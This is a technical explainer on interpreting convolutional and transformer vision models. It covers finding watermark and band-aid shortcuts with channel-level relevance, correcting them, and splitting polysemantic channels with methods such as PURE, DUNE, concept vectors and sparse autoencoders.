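The result for the safe covers one photograph and 20 channels. Other channels could carry information about the watermark, and the prediction might depend more on the watermark when the safe is partly hidden or has an unusual shape. Painting over the watermark in many photographs of safes would test more directly how much the prediction depends on it.

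Achtibat and colleagues then searched in the other direction, from channel 361 to the classes for which it was most relevant. They found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Many were so faint that a person could easily miss them, but the channel heatmaps showed where they were. Investigating one photograph had led them to a fault in the dataset that affected several classes.

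Deleting channel 361 would be a poor remedy because the network also uses it for whiskers and spiders' webs. Achtibat and colleagues recommend correcting the affected classes separately.

### Band-aids in skin-lesion images

The second case comes from ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs used to train classifiers for melanoma and other conditions. Many show colourful band-aids, mostly beside harmless lesions. A classifier that treats a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is harmless could miss a melanoma. In a VGG-16 trained on this collection, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel for colourful band-aids in the last convolutional layer and one for yellow in the first.

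Instead of zeroing these channels, they patched band-aids into the network's activations. They took a photograph with a band-aid and copied the activations at the positions it covered into the runs for 160 photographs without one. The replacement was gradual:

Z(α) = Z + α · M · (Z_band-aid − Z)

Z is the original set of activations, M is 1 at the positions covered by the band-aid and 0 elsewhere, and α rises from 0 to 1. As α rose, the average score for an ordinary mole increased more than any other, the score for melanoma fell the most, and in some cases the predicted class changed.

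They also did the reverse with 25 photographs that contained band-aids, replacing the activations at those positions with average activations from a photograph of plain skin. The score for an ordinary mole fell.

On its own, the insertion test has two weaknesses. The inserted band-aid may cover part of the lesion, which could lower the melanoma score even if the network doesn't use band-aids as a shortcut. Also, each unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a patch 196 pixels wide, so the copied activations may carry information about the other photograph's lesion as well as its band-aid. The reverse test helps with the first problem because it removes a band-aid without hiding the lesion. Achtibat and colleagues also repeated the insertion in the first layer, where each unit responds to only a few pixels, and the score for an ordinary mole also rose. Together, the tests are good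 evidence that the network uses band-aids.

The patching results are weaker evidence about the band-aid channel in particular, because the patches replaced the activations of every channel at the chosen positions. The band-aid channel's relevance rose when a patch added a band-aid and fell when a patch removed one, as one would expect from copying its activations. Patching that channel alone would show how much of the effect on the prediction passes through it.

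### Finding and correcting shortcuts

Both cases began when a person noticed something odd in one photograph. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic procedure, Reveal2Revise, which some of CRP's developers helped create. It searches a whole dataset for unusual patterns of relevance, models the suspected artefact, corrects the network and then tests it again.

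When Pahde and colleagues grouped melanoma photographs by their class heatmaps, they found the dark circles left by microscopes, which always appear in the same place. Photographs with rulers were scattered across the groups, because a ruler can lie anywhere. Grouping the photographs by the relevance of their hidden channels brought those with rulers together. The search for artefacts can still miss one that is too common to look unusual, and an unusual group may reflect a rare but valid medical sign, so an expert has to inspect the results.

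*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for shortcuts by studying a network's mistakes, without needing labels for the shortcuts. Suppose a classifier relies on watery backgrounds to recognise waterbirds. If it misses a waterbird on land, the smallest correction would strengthen the "water" concept, but if it mistakes a landbird on a lake for a waterbird, the smallest correction would weaken it. Features of the birds themselves show much less of this asymmetry. Suppressing the shortcut concepts found this way substantially improved accuracy on the group of images classified least accurately in each of two standard benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA.

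A person can also make the selection. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked which concepts used by two classifiers designed to be interpretable seemed irrelevant, such as snow in photographs of wolves. This depends on people recognising a shortcut, which is harder for the whiskers-and-watermarks channel than for snow.

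Once the investigator knows the artefact, they can correct the network in several ways. Retraining on better data is the most thorough but can take a lot of resources. Training the existing network a little further, with a penalty for relying on the artefact, takes fewer. The option that takes the fewest is to leave the weights alone and remove the artefact's signal from the activations each time the network runs. The method P-ClArC does this for every image, using a weighted combination of channels to represent the artefact. Its reactive version does so only when an image meets a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact.

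Pahde and colleagues compared these methods on ResNet-50 networks that had learned artificial shortcuts. The table gives the accuracy of the two versions of P-ClArC. For the last column, the researchers added the artefact to test images of every class.

| Images and artefact | Every image corrected, clean test | Reactive correction, clean test | Reactive correction, artefact added |
|---|---|---|---|
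| Skin lesions, microscope circle | 82% | 87% | 60% |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 83% | 97% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 72% | 81% | 76% |

Correcting every image lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 to 14 points compared with the reactive version. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. It occurs when the signal removed for the artefact also contains information about valid features, much as deleting channel 361 would affect pumas. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to reduce the overlap by separating the representations of different concepts before removing one. In its experiments with a VGG-16, the separated representation of a timestamp also located the timestamp more precisely in the image.

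All the methods Pahde and colleagues tested improved accuracy on images with the artefact, but they didn't always remove the network's dependence on it. After the reactive correction, adding a microscope circle still lowered accuracy on skin lesions by 27 points. A heatmap with less relevance on the circle would not have shown how large this drop was, so a corrected network needs testing on images with and without the artefact.

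## When a concept is not held by a single channel

Finding, naming, tracing and ablating a channel all assume that one channel encodes one concept, but Achtibat and colleagues accept that, in general, sets of channels encode concepts. The assumption can fail in three ways:

- One channel responds to several unrelated patterns. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe channel 1660 of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.
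- Several channels respond to one concept, so each of them shows only part of how the network uses it.
- A concept corresponds to a mixture of channels, and no single channel responds to it alone.

Mixtures are the hardest to spot. Suppose stripes produce an activation of 4 in channel A and 2 in channel B, while wire netting produces 2 in A and 4 in B. Both channels respond to both patterns, so each looks polysemantic on its own. But 2A − B is 6 for stripes and 0 for netting. Researchers call a set of weights like (2, −1) a direction in the space with one axis per channel. A channel can therefore look polysemantic because the network's concepts don't line up with the axes.

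### Why a network might pack in extra features

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, but the network recognises 1,000 classes, each with many distinguishing features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has channels by using a different direction for each feature, with some overlap between directions.

Suppose a layer has two channels, whose values can be negative, and must represent three features: "clock", "cauliflower" and "stripes". It can represent them with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. If a photograph shows only a clock, the activations are 1 and 0, and the three readings are 1, −0.5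 and −0.5, which become the correct values 1, 0 and 0. If it shows a clock and a cauliflower, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength.

This arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together, as with a beak and a car mirror (Hesse and colleagues). But no arrangement can remove the overlap entirely. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bound which implies that if m unrelated features of length 1 share d channels, their squared overlaps add up to at least m − d, counting each pair in both directions. For three features in two channels the minimum is 1, and in the example the total is 1.5.

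A polysemantic channel doesn't prove superposition. Hesse and colleagues mention another possible cause: the network has enough dimensions for its features but has learned directions that don't match its channels. Some of the directions a network uses may also mean nothing to a person. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer could break down into nearly perpendicular directions without any of them matching a human concept. It also cites work suggesting that some concepts need several dimensions.

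If any group of channels might encode a concept, an investigator can't check every group. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes the problem as exponentially harder than interpreting single units. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 possible pairs and more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible groups.

### Four channels that respond to buttons

The simplest remedy is to look for channels that behave alike and treat them as a group. Achtibat and colleagues did this in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 with BatchNorm. To compare channels q and p, they run q's reference images through the network and calculate the cosine similarity of the two channels' activation grids for each image:

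cos(q, p) = (1/k) Σ_m (z_q · z_p) / (|z_q| |z_p|)

Here k is the number of reference images, and z_q and z_p are the two grids for image m, written out as lists. The final similarity is the average of this result and the result of the same calculation with p's reference images. Activations after the ReLU are never negative, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1. If q's grid is 4, 3, 0, 0 and p's is 3, 4, 0, 0, the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If p's grid is 0, 0, 2, 5 instead, the cosine is 0.

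This measure compares where two channels are active within an image. It ignores how strongly they are active, so a channel that barely responds to buttons can get a high score with one that responds strongly. Two channels that detect different properties of the same object, such as its outline and its colour, can also get a high score.

One of the resulting groups contained channels 7, 94, 357 and 446, whose reference images all show buttons or keys. Achtibat and colleagues wanted to know whether these channels were redundant, worked together or helped the network tell classes apart. They compared channel heatmaps for a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop:

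| Channel | Reference images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | Weakly negative or none |

The activation grids were partly similar in both photographs, but the network used the channels in opposite ways. Channel 446 mattered little to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard".

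Merging the four channels into one "button" concept would have hidden this. If the round-button channels had relevances of 2 and 1 for "remote control" and the keyboard channel had −2, the merged concept would have a relevance of 1, which would hide the keyboard channel's evidence against the class. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the pattern with one photograph per class and don't ablate the channels. Their examples are therefore a good reason to check a group before merging it, but they don't show how often similar channels play opposite roles.

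Grouping channels requires no labels and little computation. With eight reference images per channel, comparing all 512 channels takes 4,096 runs through the network. An investigator can visualise a group by showing each member's reference images side by side, and trace its relevance to pixels with a CRP mask that keeps all the members. Grouping doesn't help with a polysemantic channel, because every group containing that channel also includes its unrelated patterns.

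### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

A channel that responds to clocks and cauliflowers may activate similarly for both, but different channels in the layer below are likely to cause each activation. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to split the channel.

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the channel most.
2. For each image, calculate how much each channel in the layer below contributed to the activation, using gradient times activation.
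3. Sort the 100 lists of contributions into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that needs to be told how many clusters to find.
4. Treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" channel, and assign any new photograph to the cluster whose centre is nearest.

Suppose one of the lower channels detects thin bars and another detects bumpy texture. A clock might get contributions of 8 from the first and 1 from the second, and a cauliflower 1 and 7. The two objects are hard to tell apart from their totals of 9 and 8, but the separate contributions distinguish them.

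Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. It split one ResNet-50 unit into one for lipsticks and one for boars, and another into one for white spots on dark round objects and one for white spots on birds' wings. To measure how distinct the clusters were, they cropped the images to the relevant part and compared the crops' CLIP embeddings. PURE's clusters were more distinct than those based on the layer's activations, and almost as distinct as those based on embeddings of the crops from DINOv2, a large vision model. Activations did worse partly because they reflect everything in the photograph. For a unit that responded to vegetation on the horizon, the activations also depended on whether the scene contained boats or aeroplanes.

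People didn't judge the clusters, so the evidence depends on CLIP's measure of image similarity matching human judgment. K-means also returns two clusters even when the channel has only one meaning, so an investigator still has to look at the images and decide whether the split is real. The extra computation is a partial backward pass for each image.

An investigator can visualise each virtual channel through the images in its cluster. To trace one for a new photograph, they can find the nearest cluster and then make an ordinary channel heatmap. This works poorly when the photograph contains both a clock and a cauliflower, because the method chooses one cluster while the heatmap may cover both objects. The virtual channels also don't exist in the network, so an investigator can't ablate one and keep the other.

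Hesse and colleagues built the split into the network by replacing channel 1660 with three new channels, whose outputs they recombine to give the original activation. The first drops the inputs used mainly for cauliflowers, the second drops those used mainly for clocks, and the third drops both groups, keeping only the shared inputs. Suppose the clock inputs contribute 5, the cauliflower inputs 4 and the shared inputs 1. The new channels then have values of 6, 5 and 1, and adding the first two and subtracting the third gives the original 10. The network's predictions don't change, and an investigator can apply ablation, CRP or image generation to each new channel.

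Hesse and colleagues measured the new channels' activations as a percentage of the original channel's for all the polysemantic channels they identified in the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50. The two main new channels averaged 114% and −9% on images of the first concept, and −21% and 125% on images of the second. Synthetic images for the separated clock channel still contained faint traces of cauliflower. The method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. It counts a channel as polysemantic only if the channel is relevant to two classes through sufficiently different inputs, so it may work less well in early layers, whose patterns have little to do with particular classes.

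*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labels. It clusters contributions from separate positions in each image, so one photograph can supply examples of two concepts, and its clustering algorithm determines the number of clusters. It then divides the channel's weights among new subunits, which always add up to the original. For example, if an input with a weight of 0.6 is used only for cauliflowers, the cauliflower subunit gets all 0.6, but if an input with a weight of 0.4 is used for both concepts, each subunit gets 0.2. DUNE splits each unit separately, so subunits from different units may encode the same concept. The published version works on fully connected layers and 1 × 1 filters, but not on VGG-16's 3 × 3 filters.

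### Learning a direction from labelled examples

An investigator can also start with a concept, rather than a channel, and look for its direction in a layer's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors to do this. For the concept "striped", the investigator collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, records the layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights, one per activation, form the concept activation vector, which points from the random photographs towards the striped ones.

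The accompanying test, TCAV, measures the share of a class's photographs for which moving the activations slightly along the vector raises the class score. *FastCAV* (2025), which offers a faster way to calculate the vectors, repeated the test for zebras with "striped", "zigzagged" and "polka-dotted". Both the fast and the usual method showed that "striped" influenced the class.

The vector depends on the random photographs as well as the striped ones. In the example with channels A and B, suppose the random photographs activate neither channel. The difference between the two averages is then (4, 2), which gives a score of 20 for stripes and 16 for netting, so the vector barely distinguishes the two patterns. Adding photographs of netting to the random set would correct this, but the investigator would have to know that netting was a problem.

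To visualise a concept vector, an investigator can multiply each photograph's activations by the vector, add up the products and display the photographs with the highest totals. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, show how to trace one to pixels. Their method, glCA, runs LRP back to the chosen layer, projects the relevance onto the concept vector and continues the backward pass from there. For a vector v of length 1, the projection of the relevances R is

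R_concept = (R · v) v

In the earlier zebra example, "striped", "mane" and "grass" have relevances of 6, 3 and −1, which add up to the class score of 8. If v is (0.8, 0.6, 0), then R · v is 6.6 and the projected relevances are 5.28, 3.96 and 0. They add up to 9.24, which is more than the class score. Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge that the projection breaks conservation, and defend it as a filter that removes information unrelated to the concept. But the projection increases the total here, which a filter shouldn't do, so the heatmap's values can't be read as shares of the prediction.

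Relevance would still be conserved if the investigator divided the activations instead of the relevances. The three activations are 2, 3 and 2, and their weights are 3, 1 and −0.5. The part of the activations that lies along v contributes 10.2 to the score, and the rest contributes −2.2, for a total score of 8. The concept's share is still larger than the score, but the negative contribution from the rest now accounts for the difference.

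Motzkus and colleagues tested glCA on two object detectors, one built on VGG and one on ResNet. For the concept "wheel", the heatmaps concentrated on wheels, whereas ordinary LRP highlighted the whole vehicle. Results varied with the layer and with how the vector was learned. Vectors trained on masks of the concept's location usually gave the heatmaps that located it best. Heatmaps from vectors based on the correlation between activations and labels often included the surroundings. The vectors also seemed to capture wheels of a certain size and orientation on a certain type of vehicle, not wheels in general.

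As a further check, they removed pixels in the order the heatmaps ranked them, and the detectors' class scores fell faster than when they removed pixels at random, though random removal is an easy baseline to beat. They limited the experiments to concepts that a linear classifier could recognise with more than 85% accuracy, so the method may do worse on others. Its main drawback is that it needs labelled images, and it can only find concepts that someone has thought to look for.

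### Learning a larger set of units

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a longer list of units, most of which are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from those units:

z = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

Here a is the list of activations, z the list of units and â the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and D and the constants b and c to minimise

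|a − â|² + λ Σ_k |z_k|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active units. In the example with three features in two channels, an autoencoder with three units could learn the three directions and activate only the "clock" unit for a photograph of a clock. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K units with the largest activations.

In a convolutional network, the list a can be all the channels' activations at one position. Each learned unit then has a value at every position, and these values form a grid that can be laid over the photograph, as a channel's values can. Park and colleagues did this with a network trained on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. Some of the network's 512 channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two different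 structures inside a cell. Each learned unit tended to respond to only one structure, such as the envelope around the nucleus.

However, Park and colleagues obtained these interpretations with a high λ of 3,200, which lost much of the original information. At that setting, an autoencoder with 4,096 units had about three active at each position and left 72% of the variation in the activations unexplained. A simple classifier trained on its units was still 88.2% accurate, compared with 90.3% for one trained on the original channels, so the units had kept most of the information needed for that task. But the unexplained variation could contain other things the network had detected. Lowering λ to 200 reduced the unexplained share to 24% but raised the number of units active at a time to about 13.

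An investigator can visualise a learned unit in the same ways as a channel. Park and colleagues displayed activation grids and also generated images by activation maximisation. According to *Concept-SAE* (2025), most work on vision models only inspects grids and strongly activating images. *SALVE* connects units to image regions with heatmaps called Grad-FAM, which highlighted a church building and a springer spaniel for units associated with those classes.

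CRP's masking also extends to learned units. The decoder is a weighted sum, so once the investigator inserts the autoencoder into the network, LRP can divide the relevance of the reconstructed activations among the units. Keeping only one unit's relevance and propagating it back through the encoder to the pixels gives the equivalent of a channel heatmap. If the network runs on the reconstruction alone, its class score may differ from the original, and the heatmap will explain the altered prediction. Adding the reconstruction error back as a separate input keeps the original score, and the error's relevance then shows how much of the prediction the units don't account for.

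### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, so it has no stack of convolutional channels. In ViT-B/16, for example, the patches are 16 pixels wide, so a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid of tokens with 768 numbers each. Because the network applies the same weights to every token, an investigator can take the number at one position in every token, such as the fifth, and study the resulting grid like a channel.

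In a transformer, the grid is a less reliable guide to location than in a convolutional network, because attention passes information between tokens however far apart they are. A high value at one patch may therefore reflect something elsewhere in the photograph. Many transformers also have an extra token that summarises the whole image and has no position. A unit learned from that token can have reference images, but it has no grid to lay over the photograph. Tracing the unit to pixels requires a backward pass through the attention steps, using the special LRP rules they need.

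Sparse autoencoders and DUNE both work on tokens. Chiaburu and colleagues trained autoencoders on individual patches because their method depends on where each unit is active. They note that most vision autoencoders learn from whole-image embeddings.

### Learned units compared with the original ones

The table shows part of Bağcı and colleagues' comparison of methods on a DINOv2 transformer, using eight times as many new units as original ones. Image coherence measures how alike a unit's top images are, and the description score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation across all the images. The last two columns show how well the network classifies photographs with the new units in place, and how much of the variation in the original activations the new units preserve.

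| Units | Image coherence | Description score | Accuracy | Variation preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 52.1 | 30.2 | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

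Learned units are evidently not always easier to interpret, since the units of two autoencoders had less coherent images than the original units. DUNE did best on both measures of interpretability in this comparison, which its developers ran. But when three models that can process images ranked the methods, DUNE came second to semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older technique that preserved only 57% of the variation.

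An earlier comparison favoured autoencoders even more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) scored units by the average similarity of the images that activate them, giving more weight to stronger activations. In each of the five CLIP layers they tested, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best learned unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86, even when the autoencoder had no more units than the layer. In a separate test, 71 people chose the higher-scoring set of images as the more focused one 79% of the time.

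Part of that gap arises because the score rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. An original transformer unit has both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, most photographs have middling values and the unit's score is close to the average similarity of all photographs. A learned unit is zero for most photographs, so only a few affect its score. An original unit could therefore have coherent top images and still score badly. Channels in a VGG network are often zero after the ReLU, so the gap might be smaller there.

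Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a more serious problem with the same score, which, averaged over all units, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from an untrained one or from random activations. The researchers instead matched learned units to features that people had labelled in photographs, such as a striped belly on a bird. They then used an image-editing model to change one feature at a time and checked whether the matching units switched on or off. This test clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

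For one type of autoencoder, trained on CLIP embeddings of bird photographs, the match with the labels improved with size up to 2,048 units, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. All the autoencoders matched the labels less well than linear classifiers trained on those labels, so the embeddings contained information about the features that the individual units didn't capture.

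Autoencoders can also recreate the problem they are meant to solve, because one concept may split across several units. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" splitting into a unit for stripes and a unit for the belly. Their matching method can combine up to three units and treats the group as active if any member is. This works when a concept has split into units for different kinds of striped bird. But a striped belly requires both stripes and a belly, and the group would also respond to a plain belly.

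Chiaburu and colleagues compared several common measures of autoencoder quality with a test of how well a language model's description of a unit predicts that unit's activation on new patches. The measures did not correlate with one another or with the test, so which autoencoder an investigator chooses can depend on the measure used. Learned units also need the same checks as channels, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier advice to run controlled interventions on them. An autoencoder with 4,096 units has eight times as many candidates to check as a layer with 512 channels, but an investigator explaining one prediction can start with the few units that are active and relevant.
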